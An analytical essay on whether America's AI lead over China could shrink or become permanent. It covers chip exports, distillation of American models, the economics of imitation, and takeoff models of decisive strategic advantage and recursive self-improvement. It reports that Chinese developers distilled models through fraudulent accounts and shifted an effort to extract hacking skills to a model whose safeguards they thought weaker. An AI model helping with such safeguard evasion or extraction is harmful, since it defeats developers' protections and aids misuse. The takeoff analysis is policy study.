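America's lead in compute depends heavily on whether China can get American chips. In January 2026 the Trump administration announced rules that allow Chinese companies to buy a limited number of H200 chips. According to a think-tank estimate reported by TIME, the limit could be as high as 890,000, more than twice as many chips as Chinese manufacturers were expected to make that year.

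If all Chinese chips were as good as Huawei's 910C, 890,000 H200s would add at least 2.6 times as much processing power as China's annual output (2 × 1.32). China's total supply of new computing power would then be more than three and a half times what it could make at home. The rules could allow at most 890,000 H200s, and actual sales may be much lower.

Smugglers bring in more chips through shell companies and other countries. City Journal reported that the Commerce Department has just 12 export control officers worldwide, only two of whom cover China. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would make companies verify that their chips stay where they are supposed to be. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* describes three other bills meant to close gaps in the controls.

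Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI, and that smuggling is only part of the reason. Chinese developers, however, seem to think the controls matter. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge". Anthropic has an interest in tighter controls, but the remark is still fairly good evidence, because people who want to buy American chips have little to gain from telling Washington that withholding them works.

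The Institute for Progress projections that Alexander used show how quickly policy could change the balance. Suppose that the United States starts with nine times China's compute and doubles its own total in a year:

- Without smuggling, it would add 31 times as many new chips as China, measured by computing power, and its overall advantage would rise to about 14 to one.
- With smuggling at the usual rate, it would add ten times as much, and the advantage would stay at about nine and a half to one.
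- With direct sales, it would add only twice as much, and the advantage would fall to 3.3 to one.

A single year of large chip sales to China could remove more than half of the American advantage. Over the next year or two, U.S. decisions about these sales will probably affect that advantage more than anything Huawei can build.

America's advantage in compute has not yet widened its lead in models. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) predicted in July 2025 that the capability gap would widen as the controls took effect. But CAISI's figures show a steady lag of about eight months, and Epoch's and AISI's suggest that it may have shortened. China might have fallen further behind if its developers had not distilled American models or obtained restricted chips. The controls may also take longer to have their full effect, because developers can keep using chips they bought earlier.

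### Money, researchers and electricity

American companies can afford more chips. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, while Alibaba planned to spend $53 billion on AI over three years. The four American companies' plans average about $160 billion each, roughly nine times Alibaba's $18 billion a year. Alibaba is only one Chinese company, but it is among the largest.

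Chinese developers have excellent researchers, as even Anthropic concedes. Some of the best leave for the United States, and Wang says access to compute, higher pay and talented colleagues draw them there. American AI companies can pay more partly because they earn far more from customers. So the American advantages in chips, money and researchers reinforce each other, and if China had many more chips, it might also keep more of its researchers.

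Energy is the main exception, because China has plenty of cheap electricity and can use some of it to make up for Huawei's less efficient chips. But spare electricity doesn't help a developer that can't get enough chips.

### What a slowdown would use up

A pause in research would shrink the American lead in models. If China were eight months behind when American developers paused, and kept up its usual pace, a six-month pause would cut the lead to two months. A one-month pause would be much less risky, as Abu Baker argues.

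America's lead in compute need not shrink during a pause. American companies could stop training more capable models but still run and sell the ones they have and install new chips. They would then have more compute to speed up their research when the pause ended. This is why Parrack thinks the United States can accept losing some of its few months' lead in research.

But companies buy chips with money from customers and investors. Investors put in money partly because they expect better models, so a long pause might make them less willing to invest. The compute lead could also shrink if export controls weaken, and a slowdown would allow more time for that to happen. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) adds that a country considering a slowdown needs to make a serious effort to get China to hold back as well.

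What a pause stops therefore matters as much as how long it lasts. If American companies installed no new chips for a year, while China added as many as the Institute for Progress expects with the usual smuggling, the American advantage in chips would fall from nine to one to less than five to one. If the companies instead stopped training new models for a year but kept building data centres, they could keep the full nine-to-one advantage, though they would probably lose their lead in models.

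## How quickly followers catch up, and whether they can overtake

Chinese developers have stayed within months of American ones with about a ninth of the compute, partly because they don't have to repeat all the research behind each new model. They can read papers, hire experienced staff, download open-weight models, train on a rival's outputs or steal its secrets. Each release also shows them that an approach works. These channels explain well how followers catch up quickly, but not how one would overtake the leader.

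Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes three ways a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute can try to catch up: inventing better methods, copying the leader's methods, or training on the leader's models. Only invention can put it ahead, though copying might bring it close enough that a modest invention would be sufficient. Epoch adds that each approach narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If both use the same method, the leader still has the advantage of ten times as much compute.

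### Papers, staff, open models and secrets

In 2017 Google published the Transformer, the design behind almost all of today's language models, and developers everywhere built on it. Less know-how leaves the United States through papers now, though nobody has measured how much they still contribute. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, explains that American companies guard their training methods and data as trade secrets, while most leading Chinese developers publish the details of their models.

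Hiring probably helps the leader on balance, although it could also bring China a lot of know-how. According to a survey that Abiri cites, 47 per cent of top AI researchers in 2022 had studied in China as undergraduates. But most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and thought in April 2026 that Chinese researchers still saw the United States as the best place to work.

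Chinese developers learned a good deal from American open-weight models in the past. DeepSeek built some of the smaller versions of its R1 model on Meta's Llama 3. They have fewer chances to do this now, since Meta offered its April 2026 model, Muse Spark, only through its own service. OpenAI, however, released an open-weight model in August 2025, two days before GPT-5. On Epoch AI's index, the open-weight model scored nine points below GPT-5, slightly more than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight months later.

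Theft has left the least public evidence. In 2023 an intruder obtained details of OpenAI's internal AI development, but nobody outside knows whether any rival benefited. Stolen weights would give a follower the leader's model at once, which no other channel can do, but the follower still wouldn't know how to train the next one. Theft is probably still possible, given Parrack's warning about the leading companies' security, and followers have more reason to attempt it as those companies keep more of their best models private.

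Just knowing that something works may matter more than any of these. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering. OpenAI kept the method secret, yet several other developers had reasoning models within months. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, although its figure for o1 is a guess. A small academic team also came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

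A leader can close this channel only by hiding what it has achieved, which is hard for a company that needs customers and investors. But followers still have work to do once they know what the leader has achieved. Epoch notes that even a follower who understood a new method immediately would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would make further progress in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu, two Chinese developers, still spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so copying has not eliminated their need to do research.

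### Distillation and the dispute over it

Distillation is the channel American companies complain about most. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its Claude models. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused seven Chinese developers, including SenseTime, which Anthropic said had bought records of other people's conversations with Claude.

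| Developer | Exchanges with Claude, February report | Exchanges with Claude, September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not accused | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not accused | 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | not accused | 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
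| MiniMax | 13 million | no figure |

The American government agrees with the companies. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory naming six Chinese developers. The agencies alleged that Moonshot had distilled 18 American models and that distillation was the "core" of the Chinese companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. They thought that China's leaders tacitly encouraged the practice but did not direct it. At the end of the month OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation, Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

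The accused companies have said little. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the September report, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). It had also not responded to the *Global Times* when Anthropic made an earlier accusation in June. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quoted a former research dean at SenseTime who called that accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

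In July, the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that building a frontier model in 15 days would be a world record, the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported in *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. The blogger scaling01 dates Fable's release to June, but even that would have left Moonshot only about six weeks. Other researchers said that the government had shown no evidence and pointed to K3's own technical innovations, according to Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*.

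Xia's timeline makes it very unlikely that K3 was mainly a copy of Fable. But it doesn't rule out that Moonshot used Fable's answers in the last stage of training, or older models' answers for much longer. Distillers can switch to a new model quickly. When Anthropic released one during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

China's government says its AI industry progressed independently, according to *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (The News International, 2026). Its Commerce Ministry called the September advisory groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the ministry also defended distillation as a common, neutral practice that American companies use too, and promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese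 developers. This defense is closer to a justification than a denial. Anthropic cites an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distilling American models the "back door" on which China's developers depend.

So Chinese developers probably distil American models on a large scale. It is less clear how much they gain, because a count of exchanges measures effort rather than results. Anthropic also has commercial reasons to make the gain look large.

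The best independent estimate, from Epoch, is that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from Claude, whereas about 4 billion were enough to distil R1's reasoning into another model. If Alibaba's exchanges were as long as MiniMax's, they came to more than a trillion tokens. So Chinese developers probably have enough data, and more may add little.

Distillation can save an enormous amount of compute on a single test. Across a broad range of abilities, Epoch weakly guesses that it lets a developer reach a given level with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. If the saving were fourfold, a tenfold compute disadvantage would shrink to two and a half times. That would be a very large contribution, but the developer's own research and chips would still account for a lot of its progress, so calling distillation "core" seems too strong.

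Distillation also has technical limits. A small model can't learn everything a large one has learned. R1 answered 80 per cent of the questions in a mathematics competition correctly, compared with 73 per cent for a distilled model with 32 billion parameters and 29 per cent for one with 1.5 billion. Distilled models may also do better on well-known tests than on other work. This fits a remark in April by Michael Kratsios, the White House's head of science and technology policy, that distillation campaigns let foreign developers release models that "appear" to match American ones, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). To get strong reasoning across many kinds of task, a developer still has to train its model by trial and error, which takes additional compute.

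American companies are trying to stop followers from distilling their models. Anthropic now hides more of Claude's reasoning, demands proof of identity from suspicious users and bans whole networks of accounts. These defences have had some effect. Zhipu tried to distil Fable's hacking skills and gave up, but then turned to another American company's best model because Zhipu's staff thought that model's safeguards were weaker. One company's defences therefore do little unless its competitors have similar ones.

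Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, says the sale of conversations recorded by resellers is even harder to stop than direct collection. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the government's plan would worry Chinese developers much. The growth in Anthropic's figures between February and September suggests that the channel was still wide open in the summer, though better detection may explain some of that growth.

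The surest defence against distillation is not to sell the model. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which the public can't use. But by the end of September, less than six months after giving Mythos Preview to selected partners, it was warning that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 rivalled Mythos at hacking. Zhipu may have learned from the other American model, or worked much of it out alone. Either way, withholding Mythos seems to have protected Anthropic's lead in this one ability for only a few months.

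### What older studies of imitation found

Long before AI, economists measured how fast industrial know-how spreads. For *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), Edwin Mansfield asked 100 American companies in 13 manufacturing industries how soon rivals learned about their new products and processes. Rivals typically knew of a decision to develop one within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how it worked within about a year of its development.

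A company can know how a product works and still be unable to make it. In *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981), Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner studied 48 new products from the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, imitating a product cost about 65 per cent as much as developing the original and took about 70 per cent as long. But the cost ratio varied widely. It was below 40 per cent or above 90 per cent in about half the cases, and in about one case in seven imitation cost at least as much as innovation, usually because the original company had know-how that its rivals lacked. Patents gave limited protection, since rivals had imitated about 60 per cent of the successful patented products within four years.

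If imitation takes 70 per cent as long as the original development, an imitator would need about eight and a half months to match a model that took a year to develop. That is near the upper end of the usual estimates of China's lag, but the match could easily be a coincidence. Most of the imitators Mansfield studied could buy the same machines and materials as the innovators, while Chinese developers can't buy the same chips as their rivals. However, Chinese developers can also put millions of questions to a rival's model and learn from the answers, which no manufacturer in 1981 could do with a rival's product.

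The cost figure may be more useful. DeepSeek's $6 million training run made imitation look cheaper than it is. If imitating a frontier model costs anywhere near 65 per cent as much as creating one, followers need a lot of money and compute to keep up, and will need more with each generation.

### Technologies that resist copying

Even rich, determined states have failed for decades to copy some technologies. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), argue that weapons have become so complex that a country now needs an advanced industry of its own before it can copy them. Much of the necessary knowledge is also tacit. Engineers learn it through practice and organisations hold it collectively, so spies can't get it by stealing documents.

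The Gillis compare two cases. Before the First World War, Germany quickly closed the gap with Britain's *Dreadnought*, the most advanced battleship of its day, because it already had most of the necessary industry. China spent many years trying to match the American F-22 fighter, with help from espionage. By the Gillis' account, its J-20 still fell short in stealth and engines more than a decade after the F-22 entered service. The F-22 case shows that a country can steal a lot of information about a machine and still be unable to build an equally good one. But two cases can't show how often imitation fails, and China has kept improving its aircraft since.

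The extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that China can't buy are an even clearer example. ASML of the Netherlands, the only company that sells them, built its first prototype in 2001, but the first commercial chips made with its machines didn't appear until 2019. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had completed a prototype in Shenzhen. It could generate extreme ultraviolet light but had not produced a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. So a few experienced people can start a project, but they can't quickly replace the hundreds of suppliers that ASML relies on.

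AI models are much more like Mansfield's products than like jet engines or lithography machines. Anyone who can use a model can study what it does, and copying software costs nothing. China is in Germany's position by the Gillis' test, because it already has excellent researchers and several experienced developers. Its lag since 2023 has been months rather than decades, which fits this view. In chips, however, China still lacks much of the industry it would need.

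The two are connected, though, because training a model takes chips. Know-how that reaches a Chinese developer in a month is of limited use if applying it takes a million chips that the developer can't get. As training runs grow, models could therefore become harder to match even if every method leaks. Epoch AI thinks something like this may already be starting, and quotes Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, as saying that the gap may be widening. Later measurements of the lag do not yet show it growing.

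### From following to overtaking

If American developers stopped improving their models but kept selling the ones they had, Chinese developers would still have several months of American progress to copy, so at first they might advance about as fast as before. As they got closer, they would have less left to learn. Once they drew level, they could no longer learn how to do anything better from American models, or find out which ideas worked from new American releases. They would have to pay for all the failed experiments themselves. A pause as long as the present lag could therefore bring China level, as the weak claim predicts, while helping it much less to pull ahead.

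The same would happen to a follower that passed the leader at full speed. It would lose its best source of outside help just when it needed new ideas of its own. Abiri quotes a paper by two of the philosophers who wrote *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. The quoted paper makes the general point that pushing the frontier forward is harder than catching up to it.

This constraint may be weaker than it looks. Chinese developers also use American models as assistants. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude to help build its training systems, and Zhipu used it to write training tasks and grade answers. A developer whose own model had become as good as Claude could use that model instead, but would have to run it on its own scarce chips. The 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba ran on American chips.

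The brake also matters less if Chinese developers can already invent on their own, and there is good evidence that they can. DeepSeek devised a way to cut the memory a model needs while running and a cheaper way to train models by trial and error. In late 2025 it released the first open model to reach gold-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Luong argues that Chinese developers have produced advances that are now industry standards.

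Luong's examples only weakly support that conclusion. They are step-by-step reasoning and the "mixture of experts" design, in which a model uses only the relevant part of itself for each word. Luong says that DeepSeek popularised both, but grants that it did not introduce mixture of experts. OpenAI had released a reasoning model before DeepSeek did. The biggest recent breakthroughs, including the Transformer and reasoning models, came from companies with a lot of compute. Epoch thinks this is because compute helps with research and some ideas bring larger gains in larger models. If anything, it expects developers with little compute to innovate more slowly than rivals with more.

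A Chinese developer could still make a major breakthrough first, and Epoch doesn't rule out one as large as reasoning models. But if the developer published its method, American companies could soon copy it and use it with several times as much compute, so a lead that rested on one idea would probably be short. China would have a better chance of staying ahead if it also closed most of the gap in chips, by making its own or buying them from Nvidia.

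China could also plausibly take the lead in robotics. Luong points out that Chinese factories are adopting open models and robots quickly, which produces data about physical work that American companies can't easily collect. This progress doesn't depend on American models, and chip controls do little to stop it. Rules for frontier developers in the United States would have little effect on it either way.

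### If China were ahead

Whether China's lead would be permanent depends on what happened after China pulled ahead. American companies could catch up through most of the same channels that Chinese companies use now, and some of those channels are currently more open to American companies. Developers had built more than 100,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen family by March 2026. Kimi K2.6, the highest-scoring Chinese model in Epoch AI's data from the spring, was open-weight, with no restrictions on its use. If a model like that led the world, American companies could run it and start building on it the day it was released.

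They shouldn't count on Chinese developers to keep giving models away, because those developers already seem to be closing more of their best ones. Alibaba, for example, sells Qwen 3.6 Plus only through its own service. Giving models away suits a follower, which wants users and knows little that the leader doesn't. A developer that was ahead would have more to lose by releasing its models, and the Chinese government might forbid it to. But Chinese companies have also moved the other way. Baidu had promised to keep its models closed, then opened one after DeepSeek's success.

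If the best Chinese models were closed but on sale, American companies could try to distil them. China would find it hard to object, since its Commerce Ministry has defended the practice. But it could block foreign users, as Anthropic blocks Chinese ones. American law might be a bigger obstacle. Anthropic wants Congress to make clear that distillation attacks are illegal, and a law aimed at Chinese developers would presumably bind American ones too.

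Even if China sold nothing abroad, it would struggle to hide that it had a better model once its companies and army were using it. American developers would then know that such a model was possible, and they would have more chips for working out how to build it than Chinese developers have ever had. They might also recruit some of the people who built it, as long as pay and working conditions remained better in the United States.

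The evidence on diffusion suggests that the United States would catch up with a Chinese leader faster than China now follows the United States, provided that American companies kept their advantage in compute and were free to use it. A law that capped the compute for AI research would have to change before those companies could run the experiments that copying requires. If China had taken the lead by acquiring far more chips, the main American advantage would already be smaller. The conclusion might also fail once AI systems do most of the research.

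## When a temporary lag would become permanent

Faster AI progress would make a Chinese lead larger and more dangerous, but would not by itself make it permanent. If the United States followed the same path a few months behind, it would still reach the same capabilities. China could stay ahead for good only if it used those months to stop American developers from catching up or to seize resources they needed. Having fewer chips than the United States would make either harder.

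### The length of a lead and the length of takeoff

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the classic argument for a lasting lead in *Superintelligence* (2014). The argument compares how far ahead a leading project usually is with how long takeoff lasts, meaning the time AI takes to go from human level to far beyond it. In the historical cases Bostrom considered, the leader was a few months to a few years ahead of the next project, according to Katja Grace's chapter summary, *Superintelligence 7* (2014). If takeoff lasted a few days, the leader would probably finish before anyone else had started. If it lasted decades, several projects would go through it at the same time.

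A takeoff lasting months or years might or might not make the lag permanent. A follower might begin its own takeoff before the leader had finished and still be far behind when the leader reached superintelligence, because progress would be fastest near the end. Bostrom also thought the gap would depend on how quickly ideas spread and how easy it was to stay ahead.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave the opposite view on the same page. He argued that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with a better technology still does research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless the technology is good enough to make up for the group's size. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world.

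This objection is much weaker when the leader is a large country. With a ninth of America's compute, China would need models that got about nine times as much out of each chip to match America's total AI output, which is a large multiple but far below 10,000.

In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued that even a slow takeoff could give one project a decisive strategic advantage. He reasoned that at any time since the Industrial Revolution, a 30-year technological lead would probably have been enough to dominate the world. If AI made progress 10 to 100 times faster, the lead required would shrink to between three years and about four months, and technology companies often have leads of that length.

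In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later withdrew a key step of the argument. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart get further apart as they accelerate, but the second car is still three seconds behind. Likewise, a leading project can accumulate more and more ideas that its rival lacks while its lead in time stays the same.

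The lead in time can even shrink. If a project makes only a tenth of its discoveries itself and takes the rest from public research, most of what speeds it up also helps its rivals. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

He still thought one company might gain a decisive advantage if it did about 30 per cent of the important research. Christiano accepted that a major power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress sped up. So the two disagreed much less about countries than about companies.

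### Three paths for a follower six months behind

How much a six-month lag matters depends on the shape of the growth curve. In each case below, the follower moves along the same curve as the leader, six months later.

With steady growth, the ratio between them never changes. At fourfold growth a year, the leader is always twice as capable as the follower.

The result is different if better AI speeds up the research that improves AI. Suppose that capability, *A*, grows in proportion to its own square:

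d*A*/d*t* = *kA*²

Doubling *A* then doubles its percentage growth rate. Under this rule, 1/*A* falls in a straight line and reaches zero on a definite date, when capability becomes infinite in the model. If the leader is *T* months from that date, its capability is 1/(*kT*). The follower is *T* + 6 months away, so its capability is 1/(*k*(*T* + 6)). The leader is therefore (*T* + 6)/*T* times as capable as the follower.

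| Months until the leader's growth runs away | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 12 | 2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 24 | 3.4 | 7 |

Two years before the end, the leader is only 25 per cent ahead, which looks less alarming than the twofold gap under steady growth. Most of the widening happens in the last few months, so a small gap today is weak evidence that the gap will stay small. But the follower is six months behind in every row, and it reaches the leader's level of 24 when it too has one month left.

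No real quantity becomes infinite, so growth must eventually slow. Suppose instead that capability follows an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling, starting at fourfold growth a year. The ratio begins at 2, falls to 1.5 when the leader is halfway to the ceiling, and reaches 1.1 when the leader is 90 per cent of the way there. It falls because the leader runs out of room to improve first, and the follower does so six months later. (On the standard S-curve, the quantity that grows fourfold a year is *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the fraction of the ceiling reached, and the follower's value of this quantity is always half the leader's.)

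A real takeoff might combine all of these. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026), a mathematical study by an Oxford philosopher, considers a plausible sequence in which growth starts at the pace of human research, accelerates as AI takes over the work, settles at a much faster steady rate, and then levels off. With a six-month lag, the ratio between leader and follower would start small, rise steeply, stay high for a while, and then fall back towards 1. The follower is in most danger in the middle of this sequence, but the lag becomes permanent only if the leader uses its advantage before the follower catches up.

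### Adding imitation

Those cases leave out copying, which is a large part of how Chinese developers keep up now. In 1966, the economists Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps proposed a simple model of copying in which a follower learns faster the further behind it is.

Suppose that the follower closes the gap at a rate *d* a year while the leader grows at a rate *g*. Write *x* for the follower's capability as a share of the leader's. Copying raises that share by *d*(1 − *x*) a year, and the leader's growth lowers it by *gx*. The two effects balance when *d*(1 − *x*) = *gx*, which gives

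*x* = *d*/(*d* + *g*)

Both rates are continuous, so *d* can be greater than 1. At *d* = 2, the follower would halve the gap in about four months if the leader stood still. The lag in time also settles at a fixed value, ln(1 + *g*/*d*)/*g* years. With *d* = 2, the results are:

| Leader's growth | *g* | Follower's share of the leader's capability | Lag in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.65-fold a year | 0.5 | 80% | 5.4 months |
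| Fourfold a year | 1.39 | 59% | 4.6 months |
| 55-fold a year | 4 | 33% | 3.3 months |

The numbers illustrate Kokotajlo's correction. When the leader speeds up, the follower is fewer months behind but has a smaller share of the leader's capability. To someone who tracked only one of these measures, the follower would seem to be either catching up or losing badly.

The gap also narrows again if the leader slows down. If *g* fell from 4 back to 0.5, the follower's share would rise from 33 to 67 per cent within six months and to 76 per cent within a year. In this model, the follower's share falls towards zero only if copying stops or the leader's growth accelerates without limit. The model understates the follower's share because it assumes the follower does no research of its own.

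American government testers found that DeepSeek's V4 lagged by roughly eight months. With fourfold growth a year, that lag implies that *d* is about 0.9. If the leader's growth then rose to 55-fold a year and nothing else changed, the follower's share would drop from 40 to 18 per cent.

But *d* might not stay the same, because AI systems could also do the copying, for example by analysing a rival's product or reproducing its experiments. If AI made both copying and invention ten times faster, the follower would keep the same share and its lag in months would shrink to a tenth.

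Copying would probably also speed up less than invention, because spying, leaks and hiring depend on people and institutions, which AI may not make much faster. A reader of Kokotajlo's review made this point, and Kokotajlo agreed that it made a decisive advantage more likely than in the past, though perhaps not by enough to outweigh the tendency for leads, measured in time, to shrink.

### What permanence would take

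A lag of a few months would most plausibly become permanent if four things were true:

1. AI research feeds on its own output strongly enough to keep accelerating.
2. The leader's know-how stops reaching the follower.
3. A shortage of compute does not hold the leader back.
4. The leader can block the follower before the lag runs out.

Acceleration, secrecy and ample compute would make the lead large, but it would last only if the leader could block its rival from catching up. If blocking were easy, a leader might manage it with a small lead and no explosive growth. If it were impossible, even an enormous lead would end when the follower reached the same ceiling.

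A leader could block the follower without attacking it. Suppose each country's economic output were proportional to its AI capability. In the runaway case above, when the leader had one month left, a six-month lead would give it seven-eighths of the two countries' combined output. It could use that wealth to buy or occupy scarce resources, such as energy, minerals or chip factories, and the follower would no longer be on the same path. This would take much longer than writing better software, though, because the leader would have to build and move physical things.

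The follower could also disrupt the process. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage from superintelligence short-lived. To keep its lead, the leader would have to protect its secrets when its rival had the strongest reason to steal them.

Secrecy could lengthen a lead, but it is unclear by how much. In slides from a talk, Bostrom (2017) suggested a lead of a few months if AI developers were very open and a couple of years if they were not, but put question marks after both figures. American companies publish much less now than they did then, yet the measured Chinese lag is still months, so the secrecy adopted so far hasn't been enough to produce a lead of years.

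### Whether AI research feeds on itself

AI already does part of the work of improving AI. Ord's examples include finding faster ways to multiply matrices, helping to write the code for new AI systems and running experiments to improve them. Rendall and colleagues think the importance of AI coding agents may mark an early stage of an intelligence explosion. Amodei cited this feedback loop as his main explanation for faster progress in the summer of 2026.

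Self-improvement can raise the speed of research without making it accelerate indefinitely. Researchers at Forethought, including Tom Davidson, have studied what separates the two. Ord explains the approach using an equation that economists apply to innovation:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*, where *r* = 1 + λ − β

In this version, *A* measures how efficiently AI uses compute, so doubling *A* lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The term λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help, and is at most 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work. The term β (beta) measures how much harder it gets to find new ideas as the easy ones run out.

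If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises without limit. If β is greater, growth is slower than exponential, and a follower gains on the leader even without copying anything. With invented values of λ = 0.6 and β = 0.8, for example, *r* is 0.8 and capability grows roughly as the fifth power of time. A follower that started six months after the leader would have about a third of the leader's capability two years after starting, and 78 per cent after ten. The strong claim holds only if λ stays greater than β for long enough to produce a very large gap.

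It will be hard to tell which is the case from early results. Ord points out that growth of 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third might look like the start of a runaway. The same pattern fits *A* = e^(0.05*t*²), with *t* in months, which accelerates forever but never becomes infinite. Small differences in the true relationship lead to very different outcomes, and measurements of AI capability are too rough to detect those differences.

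That distinction may matter little to a rival, though. On Ord's non-runaway curve, a developer one year into the process would be about 220 times as capable as one six months into it (e^7.2 divided by e^1.8). So China could gain a frightening lead even if a mathematical singularity were impossible.

Experts disagree about how likely an intelligence explosion is. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed researchers in 2023 about the argument that, once AI did nearly all research and development, feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave the argument a 41 to 60 per cent chance of being broadly correct, as in earlier surveys back to 2016. These answers predate almost all of the current evidence on AI doing AI research.

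Rendall and colleagues quote two researchers at Forethought, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely unless countries agree to slow down. Ord was more doubtful. In a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, he said recursive self-improvement would probably not set off an intelligence explosion, though he found the possibility credible. The interview took place before most of the summer's acceleration that Amodei described.

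### How many generations fit into a lag

The equations above treat progress as continuous. In practice, an AI system has to help design its successor, which the company then has to train and test before it can help design the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the "generation time" and argues that many models neglect it.

In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described how progress could keep accelerating if each generation of computers took less time to develop than the last. Suppose AI takes over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling in speed takes two years. The AI then works twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The times add up to four years, by which point the computers would have doubled in speed an infinite number of times.

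Ord shows that a true runaway requires the time per generation to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period. If every generation took at least a month, for example, no amount of improvement per generation could produce a runaway, though growth could still be faster than exponential.

Ord thinks the generation time very likely has a minimum. Designing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades, and a better way to pretrain a model takes months to design. An AI agent might improve the software around it in seconds, but it would soon run out of useful changes if the model stayed the same.

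This gives a simple way to estimate how dangerous a lag is, with the generation time in place of the doubling time. Suppose that each generation doubles capability and that the leader enters the loop six months before its rival. The leader's gain before the rival starts then depends on the generation time:

- With a generation time of three months, the leader gains a factor of 4.
- With one month, it gains a factor of 64.
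- With one week, it gains a factor of about 67 million.

Nobody has shown that developers could double a model's general capability every week, and the last figure mainly illustrates how much depends on the floor. A country six months behind would have good reason to find out how long its rival's generations were. Ord suggests that governments might require companies to report their generation times, which would slow development very little.

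The waiting period in Amodei's proposed law would set such a floor on purpose. That is good for safety, but it is also the most convincing reason to think regulation could lose the United States its lead. Suppose the United States enters the loop eight months before China, each generation doubles capability, and a generation takes one month without a waiting period. If a 60-day wait stretches American generations to three months and China has no such rule, China catches up 12 months after the American start, when both countries have completed four generations, and then pulls ahead.

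Without the rule, the United States would have stayed eight months ahead. So a waiting period that would matter little at today's pace could eliminate the entire lead if the United States kept it throughout a fast takeoff and China did not slow down.

The loss would still take a year, and the government could see it coming. If Washington dropped the rule when China entered the loop, American models would be about six times as capable as at the start, and the United States would keep a lead of about 2.7 months. The rule would have used up a little over five months of the lead, slightly more than the AI Futures Project's estimate for a similar wait.

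In the example, Chinese generations are also as short as American ones. If a chip shortage made each Chinese generation take 1.9 months, China would need almost 22 months to overtake America, even if the American rule stayed in place throughout. A law that let officials shorten or suspend the wait if a foreign rival got close would keep most of the safety benefit until that happened.

### Whether compute would hold research back

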